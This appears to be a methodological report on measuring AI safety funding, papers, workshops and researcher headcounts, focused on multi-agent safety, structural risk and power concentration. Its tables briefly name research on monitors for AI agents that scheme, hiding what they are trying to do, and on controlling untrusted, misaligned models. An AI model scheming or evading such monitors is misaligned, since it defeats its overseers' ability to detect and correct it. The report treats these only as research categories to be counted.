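| University of Toronto | The role of sanctioning in regulating multi-agent systems | Multi-agent safety | Structural risk |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Scalable, decentralized oversight for multi-agent networks | Multi-agent safety, with doubt | Oversight of single systems, or power concentration |
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming by AI agents | Single-system safety | Multi-agent safety |
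| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Misuse | Single-system safety |

The Toronto project is the easiest to code because its title refers to sanctioning among AI agents, and sanctioning, which means punishing those who break a rule, takes at least two parties. A coder might still add structural risk as a second category, since sanctions are part of how institutions work.

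The oversight project is harder to classify. It belongs under multi-agent safety if the danger is that agents in a network collude or set off failures in one another. But it might instead be about supervising thousands of agents, any of which could misbehave alone, in which case the network makes supervision harder but isn't the source of the risk. "Decentralized" could also mean that the project aims to keep any single party from controlling the agents, which would bring it close to power concentration. A coder would need the proposal, or at least a good summary, to decide.

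Apollo Research's project is about scheming, in which an AI system hides what it is trying to do. The monitor may also be an AI model, in which case two systems interact, but the risk comes from only one of them. SecureBio's project also concerns agents, but the danger is what a person could do with them. A search for "agent" would find both projects and three others, or 5 of the 11 awards (45%). A search for "multi-agent" finds 2 (18%). If the oversight project turns out to concern single systems, the true number of multi-agent awards is 1 (9%).

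The Frontier Model Forum published only the total amount awarded, so we can't calculate what share of the money went to the two multi-agent projects. The average award was a little over $450,000, but those two could have received much more or much less.

The two projects also show why an evaluator shouldn't classify awards by the name of the call for proposals. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. An evaluator who relied on those names would count no money for multi-agent research, although researchers evidently fit the topic under one of them.

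Two people should code each award separately, then compare their answers within the small categories as well as overall. If they differ only on the oversight project, they agree on 10 of 11 awards, but one has found twice as many multi-agent awards as the other. Where they can't settle a case, the evaluator can report a minimum and a maximum, as the SFF analyst did.

### Missing money and money counted twice

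Multi-year grants are hard to assign to a year, even when their topic is clear. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Counting Epoch's grant in the year of the award adds $68 million to that year and nothing to the next two, while spreading it evenly adds about $23 million to each of the three years. Counting by award year suits a question about what the funder decided, and spreading the grant suits a question about how much work the money could support at a given time.

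Some analysts use a moving average to smooth out year-to-year jumps in funding, but this also hides real changes. Suppose each year's average is 40% of the new total plus 60% of the previous average. If funding for a topic permanently doubles from $100 million to $200 million, the average is $140 million in the first year, $164 million in the second and about $178 million in the third. Raw totals are therefore better for checking whether a funding call had a quick effect.

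General support grants have no topic, because the grantee can spend the money as it likes. McAleese gives five Open Philanthropy grants from 2023 as examples, and three of them, worth $11.4 million of the $14.2 million total, were for general support. The five aren't a representative sample, but they show that leaving out general support could exclude a lot of money. These grants could be divided among topics according to what each grantee publishes, but the grant data would then partly repeat the publication data. It is safer to give general support its own category and report each area's share both with and without it.

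Some grants are missing from the databases, and others appear late. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. It withholds a few where publicity could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Some work on power concentration probably fits that description, which would make missing grants more common in that target area than elsewhere. In mid-2025, Coefficient Giving also stopped writing summary pages for most grants. A coder can read a description of a typical 2024 grant but may have only a title for one from 2026, so a change in the areas' shares between those years could come from the coding.

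Open Philanthropy's grants database also generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its funds. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, the chief executive wrote that the database therefore offered "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organization's work. Those other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

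Incomplete grant records can badly distort a category's estimated share of funding. In the 2024 analysis of technical grants, evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the money. Open Philanthropy later reported roughly $50 million for technical safety research that year, including roughly $25 million, or about half, for benchmarks of AI agents. If the categories match, spending on everything else was about $25 million rather than the projected $10.8 million. It would still have fallen since 2022, but by about 60% rather than 83%.

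Regranting creates the opposite error, double counting. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund before adding the two funders' totals. Government programs need the same adjustment, since $5 million of a $20 million program at the US National Science Foundation also came from Open Philanthropy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million alignment fund that includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and money from several other funders. Grantees' announcements also overlap with funders' databases. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports commitments from Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, among others. The simplest rule is to count each dollar once, under the last funder that chose a project,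 because that funder decided the topic.

No grant record covers what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this spending for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the smaller company Conjecture by multiplying the likely number of safety staff by their pay and roughly doubling the result to cover other costs. The estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, when Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million. The figure is out of date because the companies have grown a great deal since, but the omission was already large. Adding company spending to the total would probably also lower multi-agent safety's share, since Delaney and colleagues found no company papers mainly about that area.

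University spending is even more uncertain. McAleese's estimates of what academia contributes from its own funding sources range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mainly on how much related work counts as safety research.

### What one large award does to a share

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the amount and divides it into a $108 million base, which includes a small budget for regranting, and $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs.

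Suppose the funder's technical research grants, excluding the Resolution grant, match the 2025 total of $157 million, and $10 million of that goes to another program, on multi-agent safety. That program's share is 6.4%. Adding only the base of the Resolution grant lowers the share to 3.8%. Adding the full grant brings the total to $317 million and halves the share to 3.2%, even though the multi-agent program has lost no money or researchers. The program would then have to grow to about $21 million to get back to 6.4%.

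The effect is much smaller when the total is larger. If Coefficient Giving commits exactly $1 billion in 2026, including the whole Resolution grant, a $10 million program would make up 1.0% of the total, or 1.2% if Resolution is excluded. The same program would have made up 2.8% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. A funder could therefore keep a targeted program at the same size and see the program's share fall by almost two thirds in a year because its other grantmaking grew.

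Counting awards instead of dollars keeps one grant from dominating, but it gives tiny grants the same weight as huge ones. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the crowdfunding platform Manifund made 234 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving made 226 totaling about $400 million. The average Coefficient Giving grant was almost 70 times as large. An evaluator should report both the number of awards and the dollars, and give the dollar shares with and without the largest award. Conditional money should be listed separately until the grantee meets the conditions.

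The size of an award is also a poor guide to how many people it adds to a field. Some of Resolution's money will pay for computing power, and its founding team came from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, which already worked on AI safety. Resolution may well bring in new people too, since it aims for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. But a $10 million program for historians, who need little computing power, might bring in more newcomers per dollar.

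### Paying for research and changing it

Grant records show that targeted calls can quickly change what a funder pays for. Most of the evaluation grants in the 2024 analysis came from a single Open Philanthropy call for benchmarks. The next year, according to Coefficient Giving, a call covering several technical research directions helped more than triple its giving in that field. Changes this large, within about a year of the calls, are hard to attribute to chance.

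When a funder sets aside $25 million for benchmarks and then awards it, its benchmark spending rises by $25 million whether or not researchers change what they study. The same entry in the database could describe a team that left interpretability to build benchmarks or one that had built them for years.

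## What counts of papers and workshops show

A team's papers can show which of these happened, because they record what its members worked on before and after the funding arrived. Several groups have counted AI safety papers by topic, and their counts suggest that multi-agent safety makes up at most 2%. The two largest counts don't report whether that share has risen since 2024, and they have no category for structural risk or power concentration.

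### A baseline from three companies

Delaney and colleagues found their 80 papers from 2022 to mid-2024 by going through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and searching arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. They counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They chose each paper's category from its title and abstract, using a language model as a check.

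| Category | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training AI systems on people's judgments, even where outputs are hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Reliable behavior on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
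| Power-seeking tendencies | Whether AI systems seek power, and how to prevent it | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Getting AI systems to report their beliefs accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI systems that are safe by construction | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Making a model worse at dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Simple demonstrations of deception and similar behavior, built for study | 1 | 1% |
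| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

The study has no figures for structural risk or power concentration. The category "power-seeking tendencies" covers AI systems that seek power, not people who use AI to gain it. Delaney and colleagues also left out "systemic" safety research, which looks at the settings in which AI systems operate and would include much of the work on structural risk. The companies' output in these two areas is therefore unknown.

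Even the count of zero for multi-agent safety depends on what qualifies as safety research. Delaney and colleagues excluded DeepMind's research on how AI agents interact in general because it wasn't specifically about safety. They cite a 2023 paper by Agapiou and colleagues as an example. Relabeling similar work as safety research would be enough to raise the count above zero.

The search also missed some papers. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, estimated that the search had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. He listed three clear omissions and two more papers that would count under a generous definition. Delaney replied that most of them had no matching term in the title and no link on the company's website, and declined to add them because that would treat the companies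 inconsistently. Adding all five would raise interpretability's share only from 24% to 28%, but where the study found no papers in a category, a single missed paper would make that finding wrong.

Delaney also explained in the comments that the team had coded a paper on "prover-verifier games", in which two models interact, under human feedback. That seems right because the interaction is a way of training a model and not a source of risk. Anyone repeating the study for 2025 and 2026 would need to use the same search terms and coding decisions. They should also start from the corrected version, since faulty code had excluded relevant papers from the first one.

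*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a repeat so far. It reused the 2024 data and collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, 383 of them from the companies. The increase from 80 company papers to 383 doesn't measure growth, because the new study added two companies, covered a period twice as long (January 2020 to March 2025), and included research on AI systems already in use. For much of the analysis, it also divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

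Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A topic's share of company papers can therefore change with what a company decides to publish, even if its staff keep working on the same things.

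### Two counts of the large conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to screen titles and abstracts for anything that might be about safety or ethics, then used a second model to check the candidates in more detail and drop those in which safety was only a side note. The second step reduced 3,172 possible safety papers to 2,182. The number of safety papers remaining after this step rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

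*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a similar share for 2025, 6.1%, across three conferences. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both counts used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into nearly identical classes. If those models tend to mistake some kind of paper for safety research, both counts could contain the same error.

Silva found that safety research had moved from understanding models toward attacking and constraining them. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while research on attacks, defenses, alignment training and threats rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

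The number of papers on agent foundations seems to have risen slightly, from 6 (17.6% of 34) to about 8 (0.6% of 1,282), although Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared. The number on interpretability and related work rose from 19 to about 417. A falling share therefore doesn't show displacement, since the topic may have lost no researchers.

The two counts differ on which subfield was largest in the early years. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) was largest from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. Much of the difference probably comes from Silva's rules, which classify robustness work as safety research when it concerns language models or agents but put work on narrow image-recognition models in a separate reliability class. The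 two counts therefore can't be joined into a single series.

Both counts have a category for multi-agent safety, which contains 19 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count (0.9%) and 45 of the 2,328 in the three-conference count (1.9%). A random set of 80 safety papers would contain none on multi-agent safety about half the time at Silva's rate, and about one time in five at the higher rate. The zero in the company study is therefore weak evidence that AI companies neglected multi-agent safety more than other researchers did.

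Neither write-up gives the number of multi-agent papers by year. The data behind the three-conference count are public, so anyone could work out the yearly numbers, but they would need to allow for the growth of safety research as a whole. If multi-agent safety had stayed at 1.9% of safety papers, the number of multi-agent papers would have risen from about 7 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 19 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, one of the three conferences. Only a number well above 19 in 2026 would suggest that the topic's share had grown.

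### How definitions and search terms exclude topics

Some counts use categories that include none of the three target areas. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences from 2022 to 2025. It sorted the papers into five types of risk: discrimination and hate speech, harmful content, malicious uses, information hazards such as false statements, and threats to cognition and mental health. Discrimination and information hazards were the most common topics, and only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 addressed threats to cognition and mental health.

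These categories suit the argument of *Brainrot* that AI developers and researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills. A paper on collusion between pricing agents might count as safety research because its abstract contains the word "harm" or "risk", but would fit none of the five types. Chalkidis and Søgaard also deliberately left out socioeconomic risks, and so probably left out much of the research on structural risk.

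Search terms can exclude a topic before anyone starts sorting papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, drew on a search of two large databases in November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in the life of an AI system, such as "design" or "deploy". The search returned 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read through these and kept 383.

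The largest of their eight risk types was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as classifying images whose labels contain mistakes. This is roughly what one would expect from a search for "robust", a word statisticians have long used for methods that tolerate bad data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety covers much more than existential risk. The papers they found support this, but the field would probably have looked narrower if they had left "robust" out of the search.

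Suppose an economist writes a paper called "Tacit collusion between pricing algorithms". If its title, abstract and keywords contain no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", the review's search can't find it. Even if the reviewers found it through citations, they might drop it, because they excluded papers specific to one application. The review includes some research on safety and cooperation among several learning agents, but lists it under methods, so the breakdown into eight risk types doesn't show how much there is.

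A broad definition doesn't solve the problem. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, safety research aims to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects". But structural risk can arise even when every system performs its intended function, as the trains did in 1914. To classify a paper on AI and nuclear deterrence, a coder would have to decide whether an arms race is a side effect.

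ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* defines safety broadly but puts it at 2% of AI research, compared with Silva's 6.4% for 2025. ETO's figure is a share of all AI research, while Silva's is a share of papers at ten leading conferences, where safety research seems to be more common.

| Count | Multi-agent safety | Structural risk | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Own category: 0 of 80 | Mostly out of scope | No category |
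| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Own category: 45 of 2,328 | No category | No category |
| Silva | Own category: 19 of 2,182 | No category | No category |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | No category | Out of scope | No category |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | No risk type; some papers under methods | No risk type; some overlap with "lack of control enforcement" | No risk type |

Silva tested the effect of definitions by comparing labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which defines safety more broadly. The two data sets share 4,317 papers, of which Roytburg and Miller labeled 1,882 as safety. Silva's first pass put 27% of those under safety, 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The two studies agreed much more closely on ethics papers.

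Smaller rules can also affect a count. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to exclude any paper about a dataset or survey "without a novel contribution in ethics or safety", and any paper that merely applied AI to another field. A new area often begins with surveys that define its problems, so rules like these could delay when it appears in a count.

### How classification errors hide growth

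Suppose 3% of papers are about some topic, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly includes 2% of all other papers. Among 10,000 papers, 300 are relevant and the classifier catches 270. It also includes 194 of the other 9,700, so the measured share is 464 out of 10,000, or about 4.6%.

Now suppose the true share doubles to 6%. The classifier catches 540 of the 600 relevant papers and wrongly includes 188 of the rest, so the measured share is about 7.3%. That is a rise of only 57%, because the wrongly included papers make up a large part of the starting figure and their number barely changes.

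The calculation in both cases is:

measured share = (true share × catch rate) + ((1 − true share) × false-inclusion rate)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share − false-inclusion rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-inclusion rate)

= (4.64% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 3%

For the second measurement, the same formula gives (7.28% − 2%) ÷ 88% = 6%, so the correction recovers the doubling. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-inclusion rate. If an evaluator assumed a rate of 1.5%, the first estimate would be 3.5%, and at 2.5% it would be 2.4%. The evaluator would have to check a random sample of about 3,000 irrelevant papers by hand to estimate a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point.

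None of the published checks gives both rates. Silva had a second language model, from a different developer, repeat the work on samples. The models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research for 98% of papers. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count for 85%, but after correcting for chance this agreement was only moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect). One author then labeled the cases where the models disagreed and agreed with the study's original labels in 96 of 131. Two models can make the same mistake, so checking only their disagreements can't show how often both were wrong.

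For an older bibliometric study, *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic adjusted each search until about 90% of the results were relevant. That is a demanding standard, since only 270 of the 464 papers (58%) in the example above are relevant. But the 90% figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers a search missed. The researchers also left out topics for which they couldn't find a clean enough search, so their list of areas partly reflects what is easy to search for. The list doesn't include multi-agent safety, structural risk or power concentration.

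The formula helps explain why some counts show much less growth than others, since a broad count can make a large rise in a narrow area look modest. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search, safety's share rose by a third, from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. In the three-conference count, it rose about sixfold, from 1.0% to 6.1%. If the three-conference count is correct under its own narrower definition, a search that caught 67% of the papers meeting that definition and 8.4% of all others would produce shares close to those in the keyword search. This is only a rough fit, because the conferences differ and Chalkidis and Søgaard meant to include many of the extra papers, such as those on discrimination.

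A change in the error rate can also create apparent growth. In the first example, if the false-inclusion rate rises from 2% to 3% while the true share stays at 3%, the measured share rises from 4.6% to 5.6%. This can easily happen when a term becomes fashionable. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that tracks research directions by searching arXiv, initially counted papers containing "interpretability" but stopped searching for the word alone because it caught almost all of general machine learning. Papers matching the search for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that began in safety research, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because the method had become standard practice. As more researchers build systems of AI agents, a search for "multi-agent" could likewise match more papers that aren't about safety.

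These errors distort the counts for small categories most. If Silva's classifier wrongly assigned 0.5% of the other safety papers to multi-agent safety, they would make up about 11 of the 19 papers it found there. The second model agreed with the first on the broad group of subfields for 85% of papers, but this doesn't establish how accurate the multi-agent safety count is, because that subfield shares a group with 113 papers on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check). With so few papers, having two people read all the candidates would be better than relying on a correction.

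### Workshops as an early sign

Workshops are short meetings, usually a day long, held alongside large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. New topics tend to appear at workshops before they reach the main programs, because a few organizers can propose a workshop on multi-agent safety before the field has produced many finished papers. Workshops also often accept short papers on work in progress. Someone who wins a grant in the autumn might present early results at a workshop the following year and publish the full paper a year after that.

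Silva and the three-conference count both exclude workshops, so neither gives the number of workshops on the three target areas. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which reports the three-conference count, acknowledges that a large part of safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. An evaluator who wants a series of workshop counts for 2022 to 2026 will have to build it from the conferences' published programs.

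A workshop's title is not enough to classify it. A workshop on "safe and trustworthy agents" might be about single agents that browse the web or about thousands of agents trading with one another. The call for papers normally lists the themes, so a coder can apply the same rule to workshops as to grants. The evaluator should also record how many papers each workshop accepted, and count a paper only once if it appears at two workshops or later reaches a main program.

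As with papers, the evaluator needs a topic's share of all workshops as well as the count. If a topic has only one or two workshops a year, one group of enthusiastic organizers can produce an entire increase.

Workshops that a funder pays for need separate treatment. A foundation might sponsor the first workshop on power concentration and offer travel grants and a best-paper prize. If the workshop accepts 40 papers, the count of workshop papers on the topic goes from 0 to 40. But if 25 of them have lead authors who already worked on the subject, and another 10 are existing papers adapted to suit the theme, only 5 represent a change of topic.

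In this example, the workshop exists because the foundation paid for it. Using it as evidence that the foundation's money changed the field would be partly circular, since the count measures the spending itself. The evaluator should list sponsored and unsponsored workshops separately, and check whether the organizers of the unsponsored ones hold grants from the same funder. The workshop would be stronger evidence if it continued after the sponsorship ended, or if its first-time authors were still publishing on the topic two years later.

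## What counts of researchers and lists of research agendas show

Hiring comes before publication, so counting people could reveal growth in a neglected area sooner than counting papers. The most recent headcount finds the equivalent of 11 full-time people in multi-agent safety, out of about 600 in technical safety research. A review of research agendas from the same year suggests at least 20. Neither source can show whether the number has risen since 2024.

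### A headcount built from organizations

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full time. McAleese found organizations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety, and assigned each organization to one category. McAleese estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

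Adding up the technical organizations that were active in 2025 gives these totals:

| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
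| Lock-in risk | 2 | 0.3% |
| Eight other categories | 36 | 6% |

The multi-agent category consists of Vincent Conitzer's research group, with 8 FTEs, and Softmax, a company founded in 2025, with 3. No category matches structural risk. The closest category to power concentration is lock-in risk, the danger that some arrangement, such as one group's hold on power, becomes permanent. Its only organization is Formation Research.

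The staff counts for non-technical organizations don't help much with the last two areas, because McAleese sorted the organizations by type of activity rather than topic. Of the 489 FTEs in the published table, 223 are in governance, 161 in research and 79 in advocacy. A historian of nuclear deterrence and an economist who studies job losses could both fall under "research".

McAleese has revised the count. One version of the post gives 645 technical FTEs, including organizations that have closed, and another, apparently later, gives 629. The 645 version lists Apart Research, a group that runs short research sprints, twice, at 10 and 40 FTEs, while the other lists it once, at 30. The number of non-technical organizations rose from 45 to 49 between the versions. The difference of 16 technical FTEs is small relative to the total but larger than the whole multi-agent category.

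Counts for small categories also depend on which organizations the compiler happens to know about. McAleese's technical table lists organizations by founding date, except for the last nine, which are out of order and so look like later additions. They include Conitzer's group, Softmax and Formation Research. Without those nine, the headcount would have included nobody working on multi-agent safety or lock-in.

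The apparent doubling of technical research since 2022 is uncertain too. The table gives each organization's founding date but only one size. Organizations founded by 2022 account for 386 FTEs, so if their sizes haven't changed since then, the field has grown by 56%. Many were probably smaller in 2022, but the earlier estimate of 300 may also have missed some of them. On the same assumption of constant sizes, multi-agent safety would have grown from 8 FTEs to 11, all from one three-person company, while its share fell from 2.1% to 1.8%.

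### What one category per organization hides

McAleese's table puts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability. Yet Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of which works on interpretability. If Anthropic moved five people from interpretability to multi-agent safety, the table's headcount by category would stay the same.

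The opposite error can happen when an organization changes category. Suppose a group of 20 people wins a multi-agent grant, assigns 5 of them to it and rewrites its website to emphasize the new topic. Someone who updates the table from the website might move all 20 to the multi-agent category, which would almost triple from 11 to 31. To avoid both errors, an evaluator would have to divide each organization's staff among topics.

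Reclassifying even one small group would substantially change a category's count. McAleese puts Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group with 5 FTEs, under "interdisciplinary", while Arb Research lists it among the groups that work on theory for aligning multiple AIs. Moving it to the multi-agent category would raise that count from 11 to 16 FTEs, a 45% increase, even though no one had changed jobs.

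Counting staff by organization also leaves out people whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, raised this objection in the comments and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The commenter estimated the center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the table listed 10. McAleese agreed that the post counts only people at AI safety organizations.

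This probably causes a larger undercount in the three target areas than in interpretability. An economist who studies collusion between pricing agents usually works in an economics department, and a political scientist who studies AI and deterrence may work at a security institute. A grant to either could add a researcher to the field without increasing the headcount.

Some of the errors are overcounts. The table lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The rest ranged across ethics, governance and the humanities. If funders' interest leads such a center to describe more of its work as safety research, its FTE count could rise without any change in the work itself.

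McAleese also cites a rise in Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. This count is even more susceptible to relabeling, because researchers choose their own tags.

### Three editions of a list of agendas

Arb Research, a consultancy, has reviewed technical AI safety every year since 2023. The reviews divide the field into research agendas, which are sets of papers and people with similar aims or methods. The same person or paper can appear under several agendas. This avoids forcing each organization into a single category, but it can count people more than once.

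The 2025 edition has a new section called "Multi-agent first", with six agendas. Earlier editions already covered much of the same work under other headings:

| Agenda in 2025 | Papers and posts | FTEs | Similar work in earlier editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 | Conitzer's group, under "Understand cooperation" (2023, 2024) |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 | Study of interactions among language models, under evaluations (2023) |
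| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 | Pluralistic alignment, under "Understand cooperation" (2024) |
| Aligning what? | 13 | 5–10 | Hierarchical agency, under theories of agency (2023, 2024) |
| Aligning to context | 8 | 5 | A cross-reference under pluralistic alignment (2024) |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 | 5–10 | No close match |

Together, the six agendas have 62 papers and posts, and 40 to 65 FTEs. These totals are too high because at least three papers appear under two agendas and many people appear under several. At least two of the papers date from 2024, before the period the edition mainly covers.

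Only the agendas on theory and tools for aligning multiple AIs are clearly about risks from interactions among AI systems. Together they have 20 to 25 FTEs, about twice McAleese's figure for the same year. Even their lists include some doubtful cases, such as *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, which treats training a model on human preferences as a game with several players. The interaction there is only a training method, as it was in the paper on prover-verifier games.

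The other four agendas are mostly about whose values AI should follow, or how AI fits into institutions and cultures. "Aligned to who?" includes *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in society. That topic is closer to structural risk. The agenda also includes a proposed index of the power that different actors have over AI, which fits better under power concentration. An evaluator who relied on the section's title would count both as multi-agent research.

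The earlier editions make the growth in people look doubtful. In 2023, Gavin, in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, estimated that the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict involving AI, had 15 FTEs and Conitzer's group had 7. Those 22 were in the section on cooperation. Related groups elsewhere in the review had another 18:

- 8 for Alignment of Complex Systems, in two entries that may count the same people
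- 7 for the AI Objectives Institute
- 3 for the Cooperative AI Foundation

That makes up to 40 FTEs in 2023, compared with 40 to 65 for the new section in 2025. But the two totals don't cover the same groups. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the largest group in the 2023 total, appears in the 2025 edition under an agenda on shaping the character of language models, not in the multi-agent section.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) can't fill the gap because its ranges are very wide. Its section on cooperation lists 10 to 50 FTEs for pluralistic alignment, 10 to 50 for the Center on Long-Term Risk and 1 to 10 for Conitzer's group, or 21 to 110 in total. The number of people could have halved or doubled between 2024 and 2025 and still fit the ranges in both editions.

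The names are more informative than these totals. The 2025 edition names 13 people under theory for aligning multiple AIs, and at least 8 of them also appear in the 2023 or 2024 edition. Some were already in the section on cooperation, and others were under causal models of agents or theories of agency. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that much of the new section is made up of people whom earlier editions listed elsewhere. An evaluator would have to read their earlier papers to find out whether any of them changed topic.

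Softmax is one of the few clearly new groups in the section. The 2025 edition names the company under "Aligning what?" and lists its co-founder, Emmett Shear, among that agenda's funders, so its arrival is weak evidence that targeted calls had an effect.

The annual review doesn't seem to have a 2026 edition as of early December. The 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, months before applications closed for the joint multi-agent call, so it can serve only as a baseline for that call. The team said in the comments that it might replace the annual editions with a continuously updated review. An evaluator would then need to save dated copies, or later edits would erase the record of what the field looked like before the awards.

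### When a better search looks like growth

The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, explains the increase in one sentence: "We looked harder and the field has grown." The number of links depends on both:

links in the review = relevant links that exist × share that the search finds

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of links grew by a factor of 2.7. The same page estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year. If the amount of relevant work grew at that rate, the share of it that the search found must have grown by a factor of 2.2 (2.7 ÷ 1.2). But the number of papers can grow faster than the number of researchers, and the number of safety papers at the large machine-learning conferences roughly doubled that year. If the amount of relevant work also doubled, the share found grew by a factor of only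 about 1.3. The link counts alone can't show which estimate is more accurate.

The search changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, Gavin included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. For the 2025 edition, the team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two forums, among other sources. This produced about 3,300 candidate links, which the team filtered with a language model and then checked by hand. The team also spent about two hours on each entry, up from one hour in 2024.

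Funding may have contributed to this extra effort. Gavin wrote the 2023 edition without funding, whereas Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 edition. A funder that supports both research and surveys of research can raise the number of papers listed in a survey without causing researchers to write more papers.

Using shares instead of counts doesn't solve the problem if the search improves more for some topics than for others. Suppose 40 multi-agent papers and 480 other safety papers exist, and nobody writes new ones. One year's search finds 30% of the multi-agent papers and 60% of the rest, and the next year's finds 90% of both. The measured multi-agent share rises from 4% to about 7.7%.

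| | Multi-agent papers found | Other papers found | Multi-agent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 12 | 288 | 4.0% |
| Second search | 36 | 432 | 7.7% |

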